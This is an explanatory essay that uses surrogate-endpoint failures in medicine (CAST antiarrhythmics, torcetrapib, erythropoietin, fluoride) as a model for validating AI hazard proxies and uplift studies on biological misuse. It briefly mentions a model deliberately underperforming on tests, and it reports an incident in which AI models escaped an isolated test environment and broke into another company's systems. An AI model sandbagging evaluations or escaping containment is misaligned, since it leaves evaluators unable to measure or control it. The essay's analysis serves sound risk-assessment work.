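# Surrogate Endpoint Validation in Medicine as a Model for AI Hazard Proxies

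## What is a surrogate endpoint, and what corresponds to it in AI risk assessment?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome patients care about, because they expect it to predict that outcome. For example, a trial of a new drug can measure blood pressure within weeks, whereas the strokes that the drug should prevent may take years to occur. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a comparable problem. They want to know whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack, for instance, before one happens, so they rely largely on tests. Medicine has decades of experience with surrogate endpoints, some of which misled doctors badly, while AI risk assessment is a much younger field.

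### Endpoints in medicine

Surrogate endpoints are defined in relation to randomised trials, in which researchers assign participants by chance to receive either a treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo. Because assignment is random, the groups should resemble each other in age, illness and everything else, apart from accidental imbalances that tend to be smaller in larger groups. If the groups later differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the treatment is the likely cause. An endpoint is the precisely defined variable that researchers use to compare the groups.

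A clinical endpoint is an outcome that matters to patients in itself: how they feel, function or survive. Stroke is one example. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of such an outcome that "is expected to predict that clinical benefit or harm". Blood pressure is a surrogate for stroke, and people take pills for decades to lower it because they believe this makes strokes less likely.

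For blood pressure, that belief is well supported. The *Update of the clinical guideline for hypertension diagnosis and treatment in Iran* cites a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 123 studies with 613,815 participants. Each reduction of 10 millimetres of mercury in systolic pressure, the pressure while the heart contracts, lowered the risk of stroke by 23 to 33%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, therefore accepts a fall in systolic pressure in place of a fall in strokes.

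Surrogate endpoints are attractive mainly because they allow smaller trials. Suppose that 2 in every 100 untreated patients would have a stroke during a trial, and that a blood pressure drug prevents a quarter of these strokes. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 14,400 patients in each group. If the drug also lowers average systolic pressure by 10 millimetres, and readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 20, they need fewer than 100 per group to detect the change in blood pressure. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap is typical of rare outcomes. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, add that many factors besides the treatment influence outcomes such as survival, which dilutes the effect researchers are trying to detect.

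The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* gives two further reasons for using a surrogate. Sometimes doctors already understand well how improving the surrogate affects patients, and sometimes a trial that measured the clinical endpoint would be unethical. Between 2010 and 2012, the agency approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate. Relying on an "expected" benefit, as the definition does, is still risky, because some drugs have improved a surrogate but killed patients.

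### Hazard proxies, threat models and uplift

A hazard proxy is a safe, measurable test that evaluators use to judge whether an AI system could contribute to a specified serious harm. Examples include a set of virology questions and an exercise in which novices handle harmless cells. Neither test means much without a threat model, a stated account of who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes how companies work with specialists to build threat models and then choose tests to fit them.

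In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Carter Musheno argues that evaluators should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome. The same test score can correspond to very different risks, depending on who uses the model. For example, an AI system may help to design an experiment without supplying the materials to perform it. That help may be nearly worthless to a novice with no laboratory, but it might be all that a trained team with the materials still needs.

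What a model adds to the abilities of such an actor is called uplift: the improvement in what people achieve with an AI system over what they achieve with other resources, usually the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it).

If 10% of an internet-only group complete a task and 20% of an AI-assisted group do, U is 2. A value of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. An obvious weakness of the ratio is that it doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 and a rise from 40% to 80% both give U = 2.

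The baseline is still essential, because a model that recites dangerous information may add little if a search engine can find it in a minute.

Ideally, evaluators would measure uplift on the harmful task itself, but they cannot, for reasons of ethics and security that Vaccaro and colleagues set out. Researchers would have to ask volunteers to build a weapon. Medicine has ethical limits too, but researchers in a stroke trial watch for events that would mostly have happened anyway and hope that the treatment prevents some of them, whereas researchers in a direct trial of AI-assisted attacks would be causing the events. A large study with human participants also takes months to plan and run, and developers may release new models in the meantime.

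### The correspondence

The table sets the two fields side by side, with a biological attack as the AI example.

| Role | Medicine | AI: access to a model | AI: a mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A blood-pressure drug | People can use the model | The developer removes knowledge or filters answers |
| Surrogate | Systolic blood pressure | Score on hazard-related questions | Fall in that score |
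| Intermediate outcome | An earlier result that patients notice, such as exercise tolerance in heart failure | Novices complete harmless laboratory tasks | Fewer novices complete them |
| Final outcome | Stroke or death | A biological attack | Fewer or less severe attacks |

"Treatment" needs two AI columns because developers do two different things whose effects an evaluator might want to know. When a developer gives people access to a model, the evaluator wants to know the uplift, which is how much more those people can now do. This is closer to studying a drug's side effects than its benefits, since the developer releases the model for other purposes and the evaluator looks for harm that comes with it.

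A mitigation is a change meant to make the system less hazardous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) also calls these measures safeguards. To find out whether a mitigation reduces the hazard, evaluators compare the model with the same model without the change. The Forum's separate brief on biological evaluations notes that developers run many of their tests before they apply mitigations, then use "safeguard evaluations" to see what hazardous knowledge or ability remains. This case is much more like ordinary drug development, because somebody is deliberately trying to improve the surrogate. As in medicine, the surrogate can improve even though the hazard has not fallen. For example, a filter that recognises the wording of the test questions but misses a paraphrase would lower the score and leave a determined user about as able to do harm as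 before.

The table's row for intermediate outcomes is the least exact match between medicine and AI. In the table, an intermediate outcome is a result that falls between a test score and the final outcome, although DeMets and colleagues use the term for the surrogate itself. Exercise tolerance predicts later illness and death, but patients also value it in itself because it lets them climb stairs. A novice's success in growing harmless cells in a dish hurts nobody and matters only for what it may predict about an attack, so it is another surrogate, closer to the harm than a test score is.

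### From test scores to actual harm

The AI measures can be ranked by how close they are to the harm, from remote evidence that is easy to collect up to the harm itself.

On the lowest rung, evaluators put questions to the model alone. The Virology Capabilities Test contains difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, and one leading model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. Evaluators can run such a benchmark within days and repeat it on every new model. One mismatch with medicine, not shown in the table, is that blood pressure is measured in a patient who has taken the drug, while a benchmark tests the model before anybody has used it. When the question is uplift, a benchmark score is therefore more like a laboratory measurement of a drug's strength than a patient's response.

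At the next level up, people answer the questions, some with AI and some without. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who could use large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of the models. Studies like this measure a human response to a treatment, as clinical trials do, although the response is still an answer on a screen.

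*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of hands-on laboratory work. It assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no protocols. The main endpoint was completion of the three core tasks. 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed them, a difference well within chance. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their strong scores on biology benchmarks.

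A laboratory trial is the surrogate closest to the harm itself, but the gap between them is still large. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and their participants never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. An attacker would have to find the materials, avoid detection and release the result effectively. As the Frontier Model Forum points out in its report on capability assessments, the arrangements that make a trial rigorous also remove some of the obstacles that a malicious person would meet. But an attacker may also have advantages that the volunteers lacked, such as years of time or a trained colleague, so even the most realistic test could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

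### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Evaluators can use a hazard proxy to conclude that a hazard is absent or that it is present, and each conclusion needs its own justification. For example, someone who cannot swim a length of a pool will not be able to swim the English Channel, but swimming a length is very little evidence that a person could swim the Channel.

An evaluator rules out a danger by arguing that the model, or a person using it, fails at a step the harm requires, so the proxy has to measure a *necessary* step. The Frontier Model Forum's report calls such steps bottlenecks and treats expert performance as a natural threshold, so if novices with the model remain well below expert level on key technical tasks, the bottleneck is probably still in place. This inference depends on the threat model being right and the failure being genuine. The failed test proves little if there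 is another route to the harm, or if several models together supply what each lacks alone. A model may also score badly because the evaluators prompted it poorly or because it deliberately underperformed.

Ruling a danger in requires the stronger premise that success on the proxy is close to *sufficient* for a real increase in risk. Together, the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Hong and colleagues are a reason for caution about this premise, since a large advantage on written problems did not come with a clear advantage in completing laboratory work. In practice, developers often respond to a high score without concluding that the danger is real. They may add safeguards as a precaution or move to a more realistic test.

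The laboratory trial did not find uplift, but it did not rule it out either. So few people finished that the ratio of success rates, AI group to internet group, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI assistance cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so its results do not set a limit on the uplift from later ones.

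Wrongly concluding that a danger exists leads to unnecessary restrictions on a useful product, which harms researchers and patients, among others. Missing a real danger could contribute to a catastrophe, so Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies large enough to make missed effects rare.

### The missing final outcome

Researchers could establish the link between blood pressure and stroke because strokes are common. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* pooled individual records from 48 randomised trials to study how treatment changed the risk of major cardiovascular events. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* could test the surrogate by comparing, across trials, each treatment's effect on blood pressure with its effect on strokes.

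For the catastrophic harms that most concern AI evaluators, there are almost no observed outcomes against which to validate a proxy. Researchers have no series of AI-assisted biological attacks to compare with benchmark scores, for example. This is the main difference between the two fields, and it is a difference in kind, because somebody could usually run a trial to test an unvalidated surrogate in medicine, but nobody should run the corresponding trial for a biological hazard proxy.

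Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because evaluators have some real outcomes to compare with test scores. Musheno describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Such incidents are far short of a catastrophe, and they are not a random sample.

A few researchers have already applied these medical ideas to AI. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, refers to surrogate endpoints in analyzing how much a clean test result can establish. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to the tests that developers run on language-model systems before release. Trial-level surrogacy requires that effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome across many trials. Vaccaro and colleagues use the word "surrogate"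 for a proposed formula that would estimate uplift from benchmark scores. This work leaves open which of medicine's standards for validating a surrogate a hazard proxy can meet when the final outcome is missing. It also leaves open what we can learn about relying on such proxies anyway from the cases in which surrogates failed patients.

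## How have drugs improved a surrogate and still harmed patients?

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996), a review of surrogates that misled researchers, reports that this arrhythmia is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Doctors reasoned that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would prevent some of the deaths.

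Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats well. The FDA approved them for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms, and eventually more than 200,000 Americans took them each year. Nobody had yet run a trial to test whether the drugs helped patients live longer.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. Before randomising anyone, the investigators tested whether any of the drugs suppressed each patient's arrhythmia. By March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this first phase. The drugs suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators randomised only those patients to an active drug or a placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989).

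The drugs had therefore already suppressed the extra beats in everyone the trial compared, including the patients who were then given a placebo. The surrogate cannot be defended by arguing that the drugs failed to control the arrhythmia in the patients who died, unless the suppression wore off later.

Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the final results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is roughly one additional death for every 21 people treated. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs should have reduced, numbered 43 in the drug groups and 16 in the placebo groups. Other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

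The investigators stopped both drugs early and continued with moricizine in a second phase, for which they sought higher-risk patients. They stopped that phase early too, because moricizine caused too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and was unlikely to show a long-term benefit, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: First CAST ... Then CAST-II* (1992).

*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) notes that earlier pharmaceutical data on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients and had given no sign of the danger. One likely reason is that a death from arrhythmia in someone with a damaged heart looks like a result of the disease, so a doctor has no reason to blame the drug. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal arrhythmias gave no warning either, because they were about as common on the drugs as on placebo.

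Pratt and Moye also found that the placebo group had an unusually low rate of death from arrhythmia, similar to the rate among heart attack survivors in earlier trials who had no ventricular arrhythmia. Perhaps people whose extra beats are easily suppressed by a drug are at low risk anyway. If so, doctors who compared patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed with patients whose beats they didn't would have seen fewer deaths in the first group and credited the treatment, a mistake that only a placebo group could correct.

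### Four diagrams of failure

Fleming and DeMets drew four diagrams of how a surrogate can be misleading. Each diagram shows the routes by which a disease and a drug affect the surrogate and the clinical endpoint.

| What the diagram shows | What happens if researchers trust the surrogate |
|---|---|
| The surrogate lies off the causal path: the disease affects both the surrogate and the patient's outcome, but the surrogate has no influence on the outcome | The drug improves a marker and does nothing for patients |
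| The disease harms patients by several paths, and the drug acts only on the path through the surrogate | The drug helps less than the surrogate suggests |
| The drug works by a path that does not pass through the surrogate, or the surrogate is too insensitive to register the effect | Researchers reject a drug that works |
| The drug also acts on the patient in ways unrelated to the disease | The drug may harm patients even while the surrogate improves |

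The extra heartbeats could fit several of these. They may be only a sign of a badly scarred heart, in which case suppressing them would not prevent deaths. Or they may cause some deaths while a weakened heart muscle causes many others, so a drug that stops the extra beats would save fewer people than doctors hoped. Or the drugs themselves may set off fatal rhythms.

A drug can help patients without affecting the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets give the example of interferon-gamma in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which immune cells swallow bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers expected the drug to restore bacterial killing and originally planned a placebo comparison just long enough to measure this in the laboratory. Before the trial began, they redesigned it to count infections. The drug had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, but it reduced serious infections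 by 70%. Under the original plan, the researchers would have discarded an effective treatment.

The diagrams differ in how well they explain harm. A drug that changes only a marker leaves patients no worse off, and one that blocks one of several harmful paths still helps them a little. When patients on the drug do worse than patients on placebo, as in CAST, the drug must be hurting them by another route, and this harm outweighs any benefit from improving the surrogate. Statisticians call the sharpest form of this the surrogate paradox. Fleming and DeMets also consider a drug's unintended effects the most plausible explanation for most failures, though they admit they can only speculate about individual cases.

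A pooled analysis of 50 trials of older cholesterol-lowering treatments, including diets, hormones and several kinds of drug, illustrates how such effects can cancel a real benefit. On average, the treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, about as intended. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. A researcher who measured only cholesterol or coronary deaths would have called the treatments a success.

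The drugs' own effects on the heart are also the leading explanation for the harm in CAST, although Echt and colleagues called the mechanism unknown. In *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues (1991) found a clue when they divided the patients by the type of heart attack they had survived. The drugs raised the risk more after a "non-Q-wave" attack, which typically leaves more living muscle at risk of losing its blood supply, even though these patients had the lower risk on placebo. Among them, 8.7% of those on the drugs died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 1.0% on placebo. After a "Q-wave" attack, the rates were 7.8% and 4.6%.

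This pattern suggests that the drugs are dangerous when heart muscle is short of blood (ischaemia). Experiments on dogs support this. According to *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a pharmacological review of flecainide, the drug provoked arrhythmias during acute ischaemia at concentrations about 20 times lower than in dogs with healed heart attacks, and within the range doctors aim for in patients. But Akiyama and colleagues compared subgroups with few deaths, and researchers still disagree about the details. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, attributes the deaths to scar tissue as well as ischaemia. CAST also does not show whether the extra beats themselves cause any deaths, since the harm from the drugs would have hidden a modest benefit from suppressing them.

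### Torcetrapib and "good" cholesterol

Cholesterol travels in the blood inside several types of particle. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries the cholesterol that clogs arteries, but people with more cholesterol in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) have less coronary heart disease. For decades, doctors therefore hoped to protect patients by raising HDL. *Illuminating HDL* (Rader, 2007) traces the idea for a drug to the discovery of people in Japan who had extremely high HDL because they lacked CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles. A drug that blocked CETP might have the same effect.

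Torcetrapib was the first CETP inhibitor to reach a large outcome trial, and the early evidence for it was strong. Blocking CETP prevented clogged arteries in rabbits, and in early human studies torcetrapib improved two surrogates, raising HDL cholesterol by 60 to 100% and lowering LDL cholesterol by up to 20%.

The ILLUMINATE trial assigned 15,067 people at high risk of cardiovascular disease to either atorvastatin, an established LDL-lowering drug, or atorvastatin plus torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1% in the torcetrapib group and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%. But major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, were 25% more frequent than with atorvastatin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher. The investigators had planned to follow patients for about four and a half years but ended the trial after a median follow-up of 550 days.

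Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimetres of mercury and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Rader argues that these effects come from the torcetrapib molecule itself, not from blocking CETP, since other CETP inhibitors do not raise blood pressure. If so, torcetrapib is a clear example of the diagram in which a drug acts in ways unrelated to the disease.

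Blood pressure cannot fully explain the deaths, however. According to the meta-analysis that linked blood pressure to stroke, a rise of 5.4 millimetres should cause only about 15 to 24% more strokes. That is far too few to account for a 58% increase in deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) also reports that patients whose blood pressure rose most had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. Aldosterone is a more likely cause, because it can damage blood vessels directly and because cardiovascular deaths were more common among patients with larger changes in their blood salts.

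Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, using blood samples from the trial. Torcetrapib had changed the levels of 200 of the proteins measured. The drug's effects on cholesterol did not appear to explain the changes in 95 of them. For these 95, the researchers used inherited differences between people as a natural experiment to estimate how a lifelong change in each protein affects health. Four of the proteins had changed in a direction that should raise blood pressure, as the drug did. This supports an off-target explanation, although the result for one of the four is odd because drugs that inhibit that protein are known to lower blood pressure.

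None of this explains all the deaths. In the torcetrapib group, 24 people died of cancer and 9 of infections, compared with 14 and none in the comparison group. Rader finds these deaths hard to attribute to either the off-target effects or blocked CETP, although he suggests that altered HDL particles might weaken the immune system. The numbers are also small enough that chance could have played a part.

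The large rise in HDL also did not produce a benefit big enough to offset the harm. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a 2014 critique, argues that if raising HDL and lowering LDL had protected patients as much as the theory predicted, the off-target effects would have had to be implausibly severe to cancel that benefit and cause harm as well. This is a good argument against the HDL theory, but it does little to rule out off-target harm, because if raising HDL does nothing, the side effects need to account only for the excess harm that the investigators saw.

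Trials of later CETP inhibitors suggest that raising HDL does little to protect patients. Dalcetrapib raised it by about 30% without benefit. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* reports that 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib and 12.8% on placebo had a cardiovascular event, even though the drug improved cholesterol readings. *Roles of peripheral lipoproteins and cholesteryl ester transfer protein* reports that anacetrapib reduced major coronary events over 6.4 years, but that drug also lowered LDL. The best explanation of torcetrapib probably combines two diagrams: HDL cholesterol was largely a marker off the causal path, so raising it did not protect patients, and the drug did separate damage. It remains uncertain how much blocking CETP contributed to that damage, although results from the later drugs suggest it was a minor cause.

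### Haemoglobin in kidney disease

Healthy kidneys release erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells. When the kidneys fail, patients often become anaemic, meaning they have too little haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. Manufactured versions of the hormone reliably raise haemoglobin levels.

Doctors had good reasons to think raising haemoglobin would protect the heart. Kidney patients with lower haemoglobin had more cardiovascular disease, and some evidence suggested that higher levels could reverse a harmful thickening of the heart muscle. The drugs had also spared severely anaemic dialysis patients many blood transfusions and improved their quality of life. *A Trial of Darbepoetin Alfa in Type 2 Diabetes and Chronic Kidney Disease* (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009) reports that belief in a benefit became so strong that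 researchers running major trials thought a placebo group unnecessary or even unethical.

*Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) compared two haemoglobin targets in 1,432 patients who were not on dialysis. The trial, known as CHOIR, gave both groups epoetin alfa, aiming for 13.5 grams per decilitre in one and 11.3 in the other. Haemoglobin, the surrogate, rose as intended, by 2.5 grams per decilitre in the high-target group and 1.2 in the low-target group.

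In the high-target group, 125 of 715 patients (17.5%) died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalized with heart failure. In the low-target group, 97 of 717 (13.5%) did. After allowing for the timing of events, the risk was 34% higher with the high target (95% confidence interval 3% to 74%). Quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

CHOIR is weaker evidence than CAST. Patients and doctors knew which target each patient had been assigned, 38% of participants left early without having had one of these events, and a history of high blood pressure was somewhat more common in the high-target group. The investigators also stopped the trial early, when the chance of showing a benefit had fallen below 5%.

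Pfeffer and colleagues ran a larger trial, TREAT, that added a placebo group. They assigned 4,038 patients with diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia to either darbepoetin alfa, with a haemoglobin target of 13 grams per decilitre, or a placebo. Patients on placebo received darbepoetin if their haemoglobin fell below 9. Typical levels were 12.5 on the drug and 10.6 on placebo. About as many patients died or had a cardiovascular event on the drug (632) as on placebo (602), and the combined rate of death or kidney failure was also similar. But 101 patients on the drug had a stroke, compared with 53 on placebo.

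Darbepoetin did reduce the number of patients who needed a transfusion (297 against 496), and patients taking it reported slightly less fatigue, which is itself a clinical endpoint. A patient who dreads transfusions might reasonably accept a higher risk of stroke, but measuring that risk required a trial that counted strokes.

Researchers disagree more about the cause of harm here than in the other cases. The harm also differed between the two trials. In CHOIR, the excess was mainly in deaths and heart failure, and each group had 12 strokes. Blood pressure does not explain the excess strokes in TREAT, because median systolic pressure was 134 in both groups.

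The harm has at least two possible causes. One is a high haemoglobin level itself, since a greater concentration of red cells makes blood thicker. Another is the drug, which may act on blood vessels or clotting independently of haemoglobin. CHOIR cannot show which was responsible, because patients in the high-target group needed nearly twice as much epoetin as those in the low-target group (11,215 against 6,276 units a week).

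If the drug itself caused the harm, haemoglobin belongs with the cases where a drug acts in ways unrelated to the disease. If thicker blood caused it, none of Fleming and DeMets's diagrams fits well, because the harm passes through the surrogate. Severe anaemia is bad for patients, but beyond some level more haemoglobin may be bad for them too. The diagrams show which paths exist, but not whether a change that helps at first becomes harmful when doctors push it too far. The missing heart benefit is simpler to explain. Sicker kidney patients tend to be more anaemic, so low haemoglobin may partly be a sign of their illness rather than a cause of their heart disease.

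### Fluoride and bone

Many women lose bone mineral after menopause, and women with less dense bones have more fractures. Most treatments of the 1980s only slowed the loss. Sodium fluoride seemed better because it stimulated the body to form new bone, and it became widely used for osteoporosis in the United States without FDA approval for that purpose.

B. Lawrence Riggs and colleagues published a four-year trial of sodium fluoride in 1990. They gave 202 women who had osteoporosis and broken vertebrae either 75 milligrams of the drug a day or a placebo, and both groups also took calcium. Bone density in the lower spine rose by 35% in the fluoride group. That group had 163 new vertebral fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could be due to chance. The fluoride group also had 72 fractures elsewhere in the body, compared with 24 in the placebo group, a difference much less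 likely to be due to chance.

*Fluoride and Bone* (Lindsay, 1990), an editorial published with the trial, noted that most of those other fractures were incomplete. Complete fractures were also about twice as common on fluoride, however. Lindsay's explanation was that fluoride produced more bone, but of worse quality. It enters the mineral crystals and changes their size and structure, and the new bone can be disorganised, like the immature bone that the body lays down first and later replaces. A density scan measures the amount of mineral but cannot show how well it is arranged.

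Bone density increased greatly in the spongy bone of the spine but fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer tissue. Spine scans alone would not have shown this loss.

Among Fleming and DeMets's diagrams, fluoride best fits the one showing a drug with harmful actions of its own. It is a slightly unusual example because bone density does contribute to strength in normally formed bone. Fluoride changed the bone material, so a given density no longer indicated the same strength as it did in untreated women.

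The main dispute is about the dose. Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994), in *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, grouped the trial's observations by spinal density. The rate of vertebral fractures fell as density rose from low to moderate values, reaching a minimum of 24 per 100 women a year, then climbed to 52 at the highest densities. They concluded that smaller doses might prevent some fractures. The comparison was not randomised, so the women with the densest spines may have differed in other ways, but it does suggest that a very fast or very large increase in density was part of the problem.

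*Sustained-release sodium fluoride in the management of established postmenopausal osteoporosis*, a paper supporting the slow-release form, reports 70 to 80% fewer spinal fractures. Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000) pooled the evidence in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* and found no overall reduction in vertebral fractures, and more fractures elsewhere at higher doses. Low-dose or slow-release fluoride may still reduce fractures, but an increase in bone density is not enough to show that it does.

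### How often surrogates fail

These four cases are famous because the surrogates failed. Cautionary histories leave out the many drugs that lowered blood pressure and also prevented strokes. The cases show that a plausible surrogate can fail badly, and how, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of trials chosen without regard to their results.

Fleming and DeMets do give one such count, for drugs against HIV. The virus destroys CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, so researchers used the number of these cells in the blood (the CD4 count) as a surrogate for avoiding AIDS and death. In 16 major trials of an early class of HIV drugs, the CD4 count improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials in which treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in 6 of the 8 in which treatment did not. Patients therefore benefited in only 7 of the 13 trials with a better CD4 count. The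 surrogate matched the clinical result in 9 of the 16 trials, which Fleming and DeMets compare to tossing a coin.

This rate covers only one surrogate and one class of drugs in the early years of HIV treatment. Applying it to cholesterol or blood pressure would be a mistake because the biology and the drugs are different.

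## Why is a strong correlation with the outcome not enough?

Extra heartbeats, HDL cholesterol, haemoglobin and bone density all predict how patients will fare, but drugs that improved them harmed people. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) showed that even a perfect correlation can lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment.

A treatment can improve a surrogate and make patients worse, even when the surrogate correlates perfectly with the outcome in both the treated and untreated groups. Suppose that lower scores are better for both the surrogate and the outcome. In the untreated group, every patient's outcome score is twice their surrogate score, so an average surrogate score of 10 gives an average outcome score of 20. In the treated group, every patient's outcome score is three times their surrogate score, so a lower average surrogate score of 8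 gives a higher average outcome score of 24. These numbers are invented, but Baker and Kramer make the same argument with a graph of two straight lines.

A correlation among patients on the same treatment describes how the surrogate and the outcome vary together from patient to patient. It doesn't show whether the treatment changes that relationship.

Adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer, are a more realistic example. Two trials had found that aspirin reduces them, and many doctors believed that most bowel cancers begin as adenomas. Baker and Kramer argued that aspirin might still fail to prevent cancer, because some adenomas are dangerous and others are harmless. In a hypothetical trial, 40 of every 100 untreated people have adenomas, 10 of them dangerous, while 30 of every 100 treated people have adenomas, 15 of them dangerous. If 40% of the dangerous ones become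 cancers, the treated group has six cancers per 100 people and the untreated group has four, even though the treated group has fewer adenomas.

Something similar may happen with the drug finasteride. In a large trial, men who took it had fewer prostate cancers than men on placebo, but a greater share of the men on finasteride had high-grade cancer, which is more likely to kill. Baker and Kramer use this only to show that the problem is plausible, since a count of cancers doesn't establish how many men will die of them.

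### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a much stricter standard than correlation. He defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test of "no treatment effect" on the surrogate is also a valid test of "no treatment effect" on the true outcome. He required the surrogate to show only whether a treatment affects the outcome, because a standard that also required it to predict the size of the benefit would be harder to apply.

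Let Z be the treatment (1 if a patient receives it, 0 if not), S the surrogate and T the outcome. Prentice wrote his criteria for the time until an event such as death. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, restated them for outcomes that either happen or don't, which makes them easier to follow. Statisticians now usually list four, as Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) do in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*:

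1. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S). This rules out a measure that the treatment leaves alone, such as bacterial killing in the interferon-gamma trial.
2. The treatment affects the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T). Without such an effect, there is nothing for the surrogate to account for. This also excludes treatments that change the surrogate in ways that exactly cancel out in patients' average risk.
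3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T). This rules out a measure that a treatment could change without any consequence for patients.
4. Once we know the surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). This rules out a treatment that changes patients' chances by a route that bypasses the surrogate.

The fourth criterion is the central one. To see why, split each group's chance of a good outcome according to the surrogate level s:

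P(T = 1 | Z) = Σ P(T = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z).

Under the fourth criterion, the first term on the right no longer depends on Z. The treatment can then change the outcome only by changing how many patients have each surrogate level, so if it doesn't change the surrogate, it cannot change the outcome.

If a surrogate has only two levels, good and bad, the treatment's effect on survival is the difference in survival between patients with good and bad levels, multiplied by the change in the share of patients with good levels. For example, if 90% of patients with good levels and 60% of those with bad levels survive, a treatment that raises the share with good levels by 10 percentage points raises survival by 3 percentage points. In Baker and Kramer's graph, the criterion means that the lines for the treatment and control groups coincide.

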